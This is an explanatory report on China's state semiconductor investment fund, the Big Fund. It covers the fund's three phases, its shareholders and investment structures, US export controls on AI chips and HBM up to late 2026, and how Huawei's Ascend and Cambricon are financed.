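# China's Big Fund and the financing of domestic AI chips and high-bandwidth memory

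## AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and why China finances them through a state fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the Big Fund for short, is a Chinese state fund that buys shares in semiconductor companies. Beijing set it up in 2014 and added two larger funds in 2019 and 2024. Each is a separate company, and they usually go by the names Big Fund I, II and III. Between them they have raised or registered about 687 billion yuan, roughly US$95 billion at 2024 exchange rates. (The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the press often confuses with the Big Fund, is another state fund altogether.)

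The Big Fund predates the boom in large AI models, and its early purpose was to finance chips in general. It matters for AI because the United States has since 2022 restricted sales to China of the processors used to train and run large models, and of the machines that make them. Chinese developers of frontier models (general AI models at or near the highest capability available) therefore rely increasingly on processors from Chinese factories. Those factories need capital in amounts and for periods that private investors rarely offer.

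### The parts of an AI accelerator and who makes them

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train or run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's, and the leading Chinese ones are Huawei's Ascend series and the chips of Cambricon, a Beijing company. An accelerator's casing holds several pieces of silicon from different manufacturers, though from outside it looks like one large chip.

An AI chip has one or more processor dies at its centre. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the disc on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit. The processor dies do the arithmetic, which for an AI model is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers.

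Most of those numbers do not fit on the die, so they have to come from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is built to supply them quickly. It consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed beside the processor. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, and the processor has to read nearly all of that to produce one more word for one user. Nvidia's H200 reads its HBM at about 4.8 terabytes a second, so each pass takes about 15 milliseconds. With memory a tenth as fast, a pass would take about 150 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units would spend nearly all of that time waiting. Serving many users in one pass reduces the waiting but does not eliminate it.

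Advanced packaging joins processor dies and HBM stacks closely enough to work as one chip, usually on a thin layer of very fine wiring. This step comes last, when the parts are already expensive, and a fault can ruin a good processor die along with several good stacks of memory.

Chip designers such as Cambricon and Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon design the circuits, write the software and sell the product, generally without owning a factory. Foundries own the factories and manufacture chips that other companies design. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the largest in mainland China, ahead of Hua Hong. Memory makers mostly design and manufacture their own products. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have long dominated HBM. China's main DRAM producer is CXMT, while YMTC built its business on flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Packagers such as JCET and Tongfu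 Microelectronics assemble and test the finished parts, although some foundries do advanced packaging themselves. Toolmakers supply all these factories with the machines that print, etch and coat wafers. They include ASML of the Netherlands, Applied Materials of the United States, and NAURA and AMEC of China.

### Why the factories need long-term capital

A foundry spends most of its money before it sells anything. A factory for advanced chips costs at least several billion dollars and sometimes more than twenty billion, most of it for machines. Building and equipping one takes two or three years, and customers then test sample chips for months before they order in volume.

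Low yield also causes losses. Yield is the share of manufactured units that meet specification. Suppose, for illustration, that processing a wafer costs $10,000 and the wafer has room for 60 large processor dies. If 20% of them work, the foundry has 12 dies to sell, at a cost of about $830 each. If 60% work, it has 36, at about $280 each. A new production process normally starts nearer the lower yield. Engineers improve it largely by running wafers through it and tracking down the faults, so a newcomer can't really avoid a period of making chips at a loss.

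Memory makers also face widely swinging prices, and because standard DRAM is nearly interchangeable between producers, a newcomer with high costs has to sell at whatever price the established producers have set. Chip designers spend their money on engineers, software and the fees for preparing a design for manufacture, which is a lot for a young company but far less than the price of a factory. So even a state fund whose only goal was to support AI accelerators might sensibly put most of its money into factories and little into chip designers.

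Bank loans suit such projects poorly because interest is due from the start, and private investment funds usually have to return money to their investors within about ten years. Chinese factories also face political risk. As Pan noted in *Tech war* when Big Fund III was founded, SMIC and its peers still depended largely on foreign machines, and a change in American or Dutch rules can leave a plant half-equipped. The Big Fund buys shares, which have no repayment date, and its backers can wait. One state bank, for example, is paying its 21.5 billion yuan into Big Fund III over ten years.

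Governments can also give chipmakers grants. The US Chips and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for grants and $75 billion for loans and guarantees, according to *Beijing answers Biden's CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024). China subsidizes chipmakers too, but according to a white paper from Japan's economy ministry, METI, investments in Chinese chip companies were worth more than government subsidies. The paper also reported that local-government chip funds had budgets of around 333 billion yuan in 2017, more than twice the size of Big Fund I. The Big Fund is the best-known of several sources of state money for Chinese chipmakers, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

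### US controls from 2019 to late 2026

Huawei lost access first, on 16 May 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, put it on the Entity List, a US list of organisations to which firms need a licence to export controlled goods. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) bases the listing on an indictment that accused Huawei of violating US sanctions on Iran, not on AI. The notice also covers HiSilicon and sets a presumption that the bureau will refuse licences. In 2020 the bureau extended the restriction to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American technology, so TSMC could no longer make Huawei's Ascend chips.

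The rules of 7 October 2022 went beyond named firms to advanced chipmaking in China as a whole. They restricted exports of advanced AI processors. They also restricted tools, and the help of American staff, for any Chinese factory beyond certain technical thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives these as:

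- logic chips (processors and the like) of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that rise from the surface instead of lying flat;
- DRAM of 18 nanometres half-pitch or less, a measure of how tightly the circuit lines sit together;
- flash memory with 128 layers or more.

The bureau also presumes it will refuse license applications for Chinese-owned factories that exceed any of these thresholds. The DRAM threshold matters most for HBM, because a company that cannot equip a modern DRAM factory lacks good DRAM chips to stack into HBM.

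The United States added Cambricon to its Entity List on 16 December 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) names ten Cambricon companies among 21 AI chip organisations that, in the US government's judgement, had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. According to the bureau's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), the restriction on these 21 also covers goods that other countries produce with substantial US technology or tools, so it can apply to a foreign foundry that relies on American machines. The same notice lists the memory maker YMTC, the toolmaker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and the chip manufacturer PXW, so it affected companies at almost every stage of production.

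The United States imposed export controls on HBM on 2 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) calls HBM critical to training and running AI at scale. The controls cover American HBM and foreign-made HBM that falls under US jurisdiction, with an exception for certain products. The same package restricted 24 types of chipmaking tool and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Some of these were investment companies, so the United States had begun to target the financing of Chinese chips as well as their manufacture.

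By late 2026, the shortage of American processors in China was partly Beijing's own choice, and it gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. In January the US loosened its policy on the H200 and began to review export applications one by one. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then held the chips back. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, puts the number waiting in Hong Kong at around 600,000, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. It gave no reason and left such sales out of its next forecast, as Betz (2026) also reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

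Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, but two days after Nvidia's statement the US limited this too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies getting around export controls. Under the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for chips bound for a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 such chips, which is small for frontier training. The rule also adds licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It gives foundries and packagers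 fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-centre chip, which makes Chinese designers even less likely to get their chips made abroad.

The next US restrictions may be on chipmaking tools. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three China-focused export-control measures to the annual US defence bill. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) describes the MATCH Act, which would extend US tool controls to European companies such as ASML. At the start of December the act was still before Congress, and Germany, France and three other EU states had joined the Netherlands in opposing it.

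### The three phases of the Big Fund

| Phase | Set up | Registered capital, billion yuan | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund I | 2014 | 138.7 (amount raised) | Expand domestic chipmaking quickly and fill gaps across the industry |
| Big Fund II | 22 October 2019 | 204.15 | Keep financing factories, and strengthen domestic suppliers as US restrictions grew |
| Big Fund III | 24 May 2024 | 344 | Advanced packaging, equipment and materials, and AI computing chips |

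Registered capital is the amount a fund's shareholders have promised, and the amount they have transferred can be much lower. For Big Fund I, the table uses the 138.7 billion yuan given by Fortune (2024), Pan and METI, though they describe it as money raised or the fund's scale, not as registered capital. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) gives around 130 billion, while Gao and eeNews Europe give about 100 billion. The 100 billion may be an initial sum that later contributions increased, but neither source explains it.

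The purposes in the table are simplified and come mainly from TrendForce, which draws on Chinese trade media. Big Fund I already held shares in toolmakers and packagers, and Big Fund II's largest single investment was still a factory deal, US$1.5 billion for SMIC. But the fund's focus did shift in 2024. By then China had plenty of capacity for older chips but lacked the machinery, packaging and processors that US controls had put out of reach.

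The fund's record before 2024 was mixed. Its former head was investigated for corruption, and Gao describes Chinese leaders as frustrated by years of failure to replace American chips. Beijing responded with a third fund larger than the first two combined.

### Underwriting, and the chain from fund to model

The Big Fund buys shares in Chinese chipmakers, taking on equity risk that private investors would not. If a chipmaker fails, the fund loses what it paid for the shares. The fund does not insure the factories or guarantee the companies' debts.

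Whether an investment counts as underwriting depends on what private investors would have done without it. That is hard to establish, but the timing of the investment provides some evidence. TrendForce noted that by August 2026 CXMT and YMTC were both raising money on the capital markets. A state purchase of shares relieves other investors of little risk when the public is also willing to buy them, but it very probably relieved them of more years earlier, when the company had an unfinished factory and no product to sell.

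The route from the fund's money to a working AI model runs roughly like this:

1. The Big Fund buys shares in foundries, memory makers, packagers and toolmakers, and in some smaller chip designers.
2. The foundries, memory makers and packagers spend the capital on buildings and machines, and on production at low yield. They buy some of the machines from Chinese toolmakers and the rest abroad, where export controls allow.
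3. A designer such as Huawei or Cambricon orders processor dies from a foundry, obtains HBM, and pays a packager to join them into an accelerator.
4. Cloud companies and AI developers buy accelerators by the thousand, install them in data centres, and train and run models on them.

The Big Fund invests mainly at the top of the supply chain. Companies further down buy goods from one another, so the fund can help produce Huawei's Ascend chips without owning shares in Huawei.

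## How the Big Fund raises money and invests it

The shareholders of each Big Fund phase commit capital and pay it in over several years. Management firms invest the money in chip companies, either directly or through smaller funds. Before its term ends, each phase has to sell its stakes to return money to its shareholders.

### Who pays into Big Fund III

Nineteen shareholders signed up for Big Fund III in May 2024. TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) gives exact stakes for eight of them, and *商業銀行首度亮相!六大行出資1140億元入股大基金三期*, by the financial reporter 鄒, gives the sums six state banks announced. The other amounts below are each shareholder's stake multiplied by the fund's registered capital of 344 billion yuan.

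| Type | Shareholder | Stake | Promised, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | Ministry of Finance | 17.44% | 60 |
| State development bank | China Development Bank Capital | 10.47% | 36 |
| Local government | Shanghai Guosheng Group | 8.72% | 30 |
| State commercial banks | ICBC, Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, China Construction Bank | 6.25% each | 21.5 each |
| State commercial banks | Bank of Communications | 5.81% | 20 |
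| State commercial banks | Postal Savings Bank of China | 2.33% | 8 |
| State firms and local governments | Ten others | 30.23% together | 104 together |

The ten others include China National Tobacco, according to Pan. The company has no chip business, but it is a state monopoly with large and steady profits. The Standard also mentions investment firms owned by local governments in Shenzhen and Beijing.

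The central government's direct share was much larger in Phase I. SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction*, a January 2026 circular to the foundry's shareholders, puts the Ministry of Finance at 36.47% of Phase I and China Development Bank Capital at 22.29%, a clear majority between them. In Phase III they have about 28%. China National Tobacco held 11.14% of Phase I, and E-Town Capital, the investment company of a Beijing development zone, held 10.13%. (Sayari's *Inside China's Largest Semiconductor Investment Fund* names China Development Bank Capital as the largest shareholder and the tobacco company as the second largest, which doesn't fit the circular's figures.)

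The same percentages help explain why some sources put Phase I at about 100 billion yuan and others at 138.7 billion. 鄒 cites a registered capital of 98.72 billion. Applying the percentages to that sum gives almost exactly 36, 22, 11, 10 and 5 billion yuan for the five largest stakes. Such round numbers suggest that 98.72 billion is the amount ordinary shareholders agreed to contribute. The other 40 billion probably came from preference shares, which pay a dividend but usually carry no ordinary vote.

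Commercial banks took no part in the first two phases but now hold a third of Phase III, and a change in bank regulation may have made that easier. Banks must hold capital equal to a share of their assets, with each asset first multiplied by a risk weight. In January 2024 China cut the weight for policy-driven shareholdings with special State Council approval from 400% to 250%. People in the industry told 鄒 that the Big Fund should qualify. For a stake of 21.5 billion yuan, this lowers the weighted amount from 86 billion to about 54 billion, and a bank that needs capital worth 10.5% of that amount would have to hold 5.6 billion yuan instead of 9 billion. The new weight is still far above the roughly 100% for an ordinary company loan, and the banks probably didn't join for the return alone. In their announcements, they described the investment as a service to national strategy.

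### Promised and paid-in capital

Shareholders promised Big Fund III 344 billion yuan, but the fund did not have all of that money at the start. Liu and Ma (2024), in *Six banks to invest in big way in IC fund*, reported that the six banks have ten years from the fund's founding to pay, until May 2034. If they spread their 114 billion yuan evenly, they will pay 11.4 billion a year. Funds of this kind usually call for money in instalments as deals come up, because idle cash earns little. Until a call, the unpaid part is a claim on the shareholders. The claim is fairly safe with shareholders like these, but factories cannot use the money to buy machines until it is paid in.

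Press reports often confuse the two amounts. Days after the founding, Taipei Times gave the Finance Ministry's "paid-in capital" as 60 billion yuan. That is the ministry's full 17.44% share, so it is more likely the amount the ministry promised than the amount it had transferred. Digitimes' *China's Big Fund Phase 3* reported that the fund launched with 160 billion yuan at the start of 2025. Phase III had just begun to set up sub-funds then, which are partnerships it finances, each with its own managers and field. The 160 billion is probably what it committed to these sub-funds, which can also draw the money over several years.

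### Sino IC Capital and the ministries

A management firm called Sino IC Capital chooses and oversees Phase I's investments. China Development Bank owns 45% of the firm, according to Caixin Global's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into Big Fund III to Boost Chip Development* (2024). The bank is also Phase I's second-largest shareholder, through its investment arm. Sino IC Capital owns less than 5% of Phase I and votes only in proportion to that stake, so its influence comes from managing the fund. It also manages Phase II, and Chinese chip companies list Phase II's holdings under Sino IC Capital's name in their shareholder tables.

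Blackridge Research (2024), a market-research firm, places the fund under the industry and finance ministries and says that its board approves major projects and Sino IC Capital makes the investments. This account is thin evidence of how decisions are really made, but the fund's appointments are consistent with it. Phase I's president, Ding Wenwu, had run a department at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Liu and Ma identify Phase III's legal representative (the person whose signature binds the company), Zhang Xin, as a former official of the same ministry. The Finance Ministry has supplied much of the fund's money, but company filings don't show how often either ministry intervenes in individual deals.

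### The 2022 investigations and the new managers

In July 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities announced investigations of Ding and of Lu Jun, a former head of Sino IC Capital. Investigations of other fund managers followed in August. Pan quotes the official wording, "suspected serious violations of the law", a stock phrase that does not specify which deals were at issue.

The outcomes are harder to follow. Almost two years later, when Phase III began, The Standard still described the fund's former boss as removed from the post and under investigation. The best-known verdict came in May 2025, when a court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes in running the group. Unigroup had received money from the fund and had built up the memory maker YMTC, one of the fund's main investments. 鄒 also lists a Unigroup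 company among the founding shareholders of Phase I. Zhao's conviction doesn't prove wrongdoing in the fund's own dealings with Unigroup, but the group's position as both an owner and a beneficiary of the fund was plainly awkward.

Caixin Global described the Big Fund as facing a reset after the corruption probes. The most visible change is that Sino IC Capital no longer looks like the only manager. At the founding of Phase III, Taipei Times reported that the fund was considering at least two institutions to invest its capital. Phase III has since divided its work into three tracks, as TrendForce reported in August 2026:

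- Huaxin Dingxin leads advanced packaging and chip IP (ready-made circuit designs that other companies license). It had disclosed only two deals, one of them 300 million yuan for 31.58% of a company that owns designs for processing camera images in cars.
- Guotou Jixin leads equipment and materials, and has been the most active of the three.
- An AI computing arm invests in designers of AI processors and of the chips that connect them.

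Huaxin is the Chinese short name of Sino IC Capital, so the old manager seems to have kept the packaging track. Guotou is the short name of the State Development and Investment Corporation, another large state investor. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Invested in Lithographic Material Related Company* (2025) calls the Guotou sub-fund SDIC Jixin and dates its founding to 31 December 2024. 招商证券's *关于拓荆科技股份有限公司向控股子公司增资暨关联交易的核查意见* (2025), a broker's opinion on one of the sub-fund's deals, gives its full name, which identifies it as a limited partnership in Beijing. Having separate managers limits the damage a single corrupt executive can do and lets shareholders compare results. It is much less clear whether anyone checks individual deals more strictly than before 2022.

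TrendForce doesn't name the legal entity behind the AI computing arm, but the best candidate in the company registry is the National AI Fund. The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running* uses registry data to describe a partnership with 60.06 billion yuan of registered capital, approved on 17 January. Its backers are Big Fund III and a private equity manager under a Shanghai state asset company. Fundable's *国家人工智能产业投资基金*, a database entry that also draws on registry data, dates the partnership to 2025 and names Guozhitou (Shanghai) Private Fund Management as its manager. The partnership is probably the AI computing arm, since its field matches and its date is less than three weeks after Guotou Jixin's. Registry entries listing it as a shareholder of the AI arm's chip designers would confirm this.

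Even if the match is right, the National AI Fund is a separate partnership with its own manager, and part of its money comes from outside the Big Fund. Adding its 60 billion yuan to Phase III's 344 billion would count Phase III's contribution twice.

### Shares in listed companies

The fund's 2015 purchase of SMIC shares is a simple example of how it invests. SMIC (2015) announced that Big Fund I would buy 4.7 billion new ordinary shares at HK$0.6593 each, about HK$3.1 billion in all. The fund also got the right to nominate one director. SMIC could spend the money on machines, debt repayment or general purposes.

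Because the shares were new, the money went to the company rather than to existing shareholders. Smaller deals also use new shares. When Guotou Jixin invested in the materials company Nantong Crystal in 2025, the company's registered capital rose from 300 million to 400 million yuan, and the sub-fund received the entire increase, giving it a 25% stake.

The fund bears the full risk of such shares, but the SMIC purchase turned out well. Adjusted for SMIC's later merger of every ten shares into one, the fund paid about HK$6.59 a share. In May 2024, when Phase III was founded, the shares closed at HK$16.48, two and a half times what the fund had paid nine years earlier. That is a gain of about 10% a year before dividends.

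The board seats give the fund more of a voice than its stake alone would. Its nominees can see a company's plans and argue over them, though they are too few to control the board. By January 2026 Big Fund I held 4.5% of SMIC through its Hong Kong subsidiary Xinxin, but it had nominated two of the nine directors, including one of its own vice presidents. Both had to abstain when SMIC's board voted on a deal with the fund. Big Fund I also nominated two directors at the toolmaker Piotech in September 2025, to replace two who had resigned (拓荆科技, *关于变更公司董事的公告*, 2025).

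### Shares in project companies

To finance a new factory, the fund often buys shares in a project company, a subsidiary that the chipmaker creates to build and run that one plant. For example, in early 2026 Big Fund I held 32% of SMIC's northern company in Beijing, four Beijing investors held 17%, and SMIC held the remaining 51% and controlled the company.

This ties the money to a particular factory. The chipmaker can't use it to pay off debts elsewhere in the group, and the fund gets a direct share of the plant's profits and of its losses, which come first. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) notes that depreciation, the yearly charge for machines losing value, often makes up more than half of a foundry's production costs, and that foundries usually write off their machines over five to seven years. For example, a plant that writes off 30 billion yuan of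 machines over six years has to book 5 billion a year whether or not it has customers. An investor with a 32% stake bears 1.6 billion of that, which leaves a smaller loss for the chipmaker's own shareholders.

But the fund can't sell these shares on an exchange. It needs a private buyer, and the obvious one is the chipmaker that already controls the plant. A minority investor could therefore have only one bidder, even for a profitable stake.

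### Money in sub-funds

The third route is a sub-fund, and a May 2018 partnership shows the usual terms. The partners committed 1.616 billion yuan, of which Big Fund I promised 800 million, an SMIC subsidiary 165 million, another investor 635 million, and the general partner 16 million, or 1%. A separate firm managed the portfolio. Big Fund I, with almost half the capital, was a limited partner, so it could lose no more than its 800 million.

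A limited partner normally receives a share of the proceeds when the sub-fund sells an investment. It doesn't own shares in the companies the sub-fund invests in, so it has no seats on their boards. Sub-funds can reach young firms that are too small for a national fund to assess one by one, and they bring in other investors' money. In exchange, the Big Fund gives up much of its say over where the money goes and has to pay a second manager.

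Sayari, a company that maps corporate ownership, counted the direct and indirect holdings of the Phase I fund. The fund had 74 direct holdings, many of them investment funds themselves. It had stakes in another 762 entities through one layer of intermediate companies, and in another 1,957 through two layers. More than half of the indirect holdings had names with no obvious link to semiconductors, but names are a crude test. One holding, the property developer Shanghai Wanye, owned a semiconductor research subsidiary. The count also ignores the size of the stakes. A ten per cent stake in a company that owns ten per cent of another gives the fund only a one per cent interest in the second company, so most of those 1,957 entities can hardly matter to the fund.

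Phase III relies on sub-funds for its main investment areas, but it also invests directly in factories. For example, it holds a stake in SMIC South alongside other investors.

### One yuan in SMIC South

SMIC South is the project company for SMIC's most advanced production. In 2018 SMIC, Big Fund I and a Shanghai chip fund agreed to raise its registered capital from US$210 million to US$3.5 billion, according to SMIC's circular on the deal. Big Fund II and a second Shanghai fund joined in 2020 (SMIC, 2020). At the end of 2025 the partners, now including Big Fund III, agreed to raise the registered capital again, from US$6.5 billion to US$10.08 billion.

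The table groups the stakes listed in Zhitong Finance's *SMIC Southern's registered capital will increase* (2025). The list leaves out the name of one holder, almost certainly the first Shanghai fund. The last column divides each group's share by the Big Fund's share.

| Holder | Stake | Registered capital, US$ billion | Per yuan from the Big Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund I, II and III | 32.64% | 3.29 | 1.00 |
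| SMIC | 41.56% | 4.19 | 1.27 |
| Two Shanghai chip funds | 19.19% | 1.93 | 0.59 |
| Two other funds | 6.61% | 0.67 | 0.20 |

For each yuan the Big Fund invests, the Shanghai funds invest about 0.6 yuan and SMIC and the others about 1.5 yuan, for a total of roughly 3.1 yuan of equity. The factory also borrows from banks. If banks lent two yuan for every three of equity, for example, they would add about 2 yuan, and the factory would have about 5.1 yuan to spend. If they lent one yuan for every three, it would have about 4.1 yuan.

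Lenders care about the equity because shareholders take the first losses. With 3.1 yuan of equity and 2 yuan of loans, the plant could lose about 60% of its value before the banks lost anything. Without the Big Fund's yuan, there would be less equity to absorb losses, and a cautious bank would lend less or charge more interest. The banks may also know the plant better than most lenders, since they now own a third of Phase III. A researcher at a Bank of China institute told Liu and Ma that he expected the banks to offer project loans alongside their investment in the fund.

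Registered capital understates the cash invested, because later investors pay more per share. In the latest round the partners are to pay US$7.778 billion, of which US$3.577 billion counts as registered capital and the rest goes into the company's reserves, so each dollar of registered capital costs about US$2.17. If all the partners pay that price, Big Fund III's 8.36% stake will cost it about US$1.8 billion, and the others will put in about 3.2 yuan for every yuan it invests. Big Fund II seems to be adding nothing in this round. Its stake has shrunk from about 23% to 14.89%, which equals US$1.5 billion of registered capital, the same sum that TrendForce gives for its earlier investment in SMIC.

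TrendForce also counted the six big state banks among the new investors, but Zhitong Finance's list of shareholders includes no banks. The banks may have invested only through their stakes in Big Fund III, in which case listing them separately would count the same money twice.

These ratios also don't show that the Big Fund caused the others to invest. Local governments invest both in the Big Fund and directly in chipmakers. Shanghai Guosheng is the third-largest shareholder of Phase III, while Shanghai's chip funds invest directly in SMIC South. E-Town Capital owned a tenth of Phase I and also held 5.75% of SMIC's northern company and 24.5% of another SMIC subsidiary in Beijing. Cities compete for chip factories, so some of this money would probably have come without the Big Fund.

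### How the fund sells, and when

A stock-market listing makes a stake easier to sell but doesn't by itself return any money to the fund. When the memory maker CXMT listed in July 2026, it offered only new shares, so the proceeds went to the company, according to 长鑫科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书提示性公告* (2026). Earlier investors usually can't sell until a lock-up period ends.

After that the fund can sell gradually on the market. DealStreetAsia's *China's state semiconductor fund to trim stakes in tech stocks* reported one such round of sales. SMIC's figures also show the fund reducing its stake. Its 4.7 billion shares in 2015 are equivalent to 470 million today, and by January 2026 it had 360 million left, so it must have disposed of at least 110 million. The fund has to sell large stakes carefully, because selling quickly pushes the price down and investors may think it is losing confidence in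 the company.

The fund's stake in a project company has only one bidder, the chipmaker. A share swap solves this problem because the chipmaker pays for the stake with its own listed shares, which the fund can later sell to other investors. SMIC is doing this with the northern company, where the fund has been a shareholder since 2016, according to Caixin Global's *SMIC Buys Out Chip Unit for $5.8 Billion in Consolidation Push* (2025). Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A in China's Wafer Foundry* (2026) reported in May that the Shanghai exchange's review committee had approved the plan. The fund receives no cash in the swap and must hold the new shares for twelve months. During that time it is exposed to SMIC's share price rather than to the risk of one plant.

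Phase I is usually described as having five years to buy, five to sell and possibly five more to finish. It seems to need the extra time, since more than eleven years after its founding it still held its stake in the northern company and nominated directors at SMIC. The money it earns from selling investments belongs to its own shareholders and doesn't pass automatically to Phase III.

In *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*, Bork expects support from Phase III to run for fifteen years, until 2039. The banks may pay as late as 2034. The fund would then have five years to invest that money in a factory, support the factory through construction and the first years of low yield, and withdraw the money. That is about half as long as Phase I has needed in Beijing.

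## Who finances Huawei's Ascend, Cambricon and smaller AI chip designers

No phase of the Big Fund is a known shareholder of Huawei, and none appears in Cambricon's published lists of its largest shareholders. The fund supports these two leading designers indirectly, through the companies that make their chips, memory and tools. Huawei finances Ascend from its own profits and from loans. Cambricon began as an offshoot of a state research institute and has since raised its capital mainly on the stock market. Big Fund III has invested in a few smaller designers, apparently through the National AI Fund.

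### Huawei's own money

Huawei is not publicly listed. According to its annual reports, its founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns around 1% and a trade union committee holds the rest for employees. Huawei wholly owns HiSilicon, which designs the Ascend chips, so the Big Fund could own part of the Ascend business only if Huawei sold it a stake. Some scholars dispute the label "employee-owned", because staff hold contractual claims to dividends and gains in value and can't sell them to outsiders. This is a serious argument about who controls Huawei, but it doesn't show that the Big Fund owns any of the company.

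Huawei is also far too large to need the fund. It reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan for 2025 and net profit of 68 billion, after spending 192.3 billion on research and development. Two years of research spending at that rate would exceed what Big Fund III's shareholders have promised for the fund's whole life. Huawei's research spending over the past decade, 1.382 trillion yuan, is about twice the size of the Big Fund's three phases combined.

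Most of Huawei's 2025 research budget surely went into phones, telecoms networks and software. Huawei publishes results for broad business segments but no separate accounts for Ascend, so nobody outside the company knows how much it spends on the chips. If a tenth of the research budget went to Ascend, that would be 19 billion yuan, about sixteen times Cambricon's total research spending that year.

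Huawei also borrows. It reported borrowings of 197 billion yuan at the end of 2022, 308 billion at the end of 2023 and 239 billion at the end of 2025. Its equity (assets minus debts) grew from 415 billion yuan at the end of 2021 to 600 billion at the end of 2025, mainly from profit the company kept, though employees also contribute money when they acquire their stakes. State banks presumably provide much of the lending, as they do for most large Chinese companies. The state therefore helps to finance Huawei, but lending to a profitable company with this much equity is much safer than buying shares in an unfinished factory.

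Local governments have financed some of the riskier work. The financial press has reported since 2023 that Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, has invested in several chip manufacturers that work closely with the company. One is PXW, which is also on the Entity List. Huawei doesn't formally own these firms, so any losses fall mainly on the city and the other shareholders. It is unclear what Huawei has promised them in return, such as orders or staff.

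### Who owns Cambricon

Chen Tianshi and the firm Zhongke Suanyuan founded Cambricon in March 2016 with registered capital of 900,000 yuan, according to the company's audited accounts for 2024. Zhongke Suanyuan manages the commercial holdings of the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chen had previously worked at the institute, according to the broker's listing document, 中信证券's *关于中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司2022年度向特定对象发行A股股票之上市保荐书* (2022). The computer maker Lenovo also came out of the institute. It was already building Cambricon's chips into its servers when Cambricon went public, according to the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2020).

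Private companies helped Cambricon early on. The speech-recognition company iFlytek held nearly 1.2% of Cambricon before its listing (Liao, 2020, *iFlytek Reveals It Holds Stake in Star Market Applicant Cambricon*). Much of Cambricon's early revenue came from licensing processor designs to Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon, which is now its main domestic rival.

Cambricon files its reports under its Chinese name, 寒武纪. The ten largest shareholders at the end of 2025, according to 寒武纪's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), were:

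| Shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
| Chen Tianshi, directly | 28.35% |
| Zhongke Suanyuan (state-owned) | 15.57% |
| Beijing Aixi, a partnership Chen controls | 7.27% |
| Hong Kong Securities Clearing, which holds shares for investors who trade through Hong Kong | 3.12% |
| Zhang Jianping, a private investor | 1.62% |
| Beijing Aijiaxi, a partnership | 1.15% |
| Four index funds | 4.20% together |

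No Big Fund phase is on the list, so any stake the fund held must have been smaller than 0.83%, the smallest of the ten listed. In July 2024, a Cambricon shareholder notice again showed Chen, Zhongke Suanyuan and Beijing Aixi as the three largest holders, with no Big Fund phase among the top six.

The figures for 30 September 2026 further reduce the largest stake that an investor outside the top ten could hold. The only newcomer to the top ten mentioned in 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) is a mutual fund with 0.39%, so any such investor must hold less than that, or less than about 2.3 billion yuan at the October share price. These lists can't rule out a tiny holding, or one that a Big Fund phase sold before 2024, but they do rule out a stake large enough to matter to the company.

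Cambricon's large state shareholder is Zhongke Suanyuan, not the Big Fund. If Zhongke Suanyuan still held its 15.57% stake in October 2026, the stake was worth about 91 billion yuan. The institute risked a tiny sum at the very start, when the company had little except its founders' research. That counts as underwriting as this report uses the term, but such a small sum doesn't require a national fund.

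### Three share sales

Cambricon has raised about 8.2 billion yuan in three sales of new shares.

| Money raised | New shares, million | Price, yuan | Total, billion yuan | Part of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 40.1 | 64.39 | 2.58 | 10.02% |
| April 2023 | 13.8 | 121.10 | 1.67 | about 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.3 | 1,195.02 | 3.99 | about 0.8% |

The figures for the first sale come from Cambricon's 2020 prospectus, and those for the other two come from its *关于公司2025年度募集资金存放、管理与实际使用情况的专项报告* (2026). Cambricon raised more money in 2025 by selling less than 1% of its shares than it had in 2020 by selling 10%.

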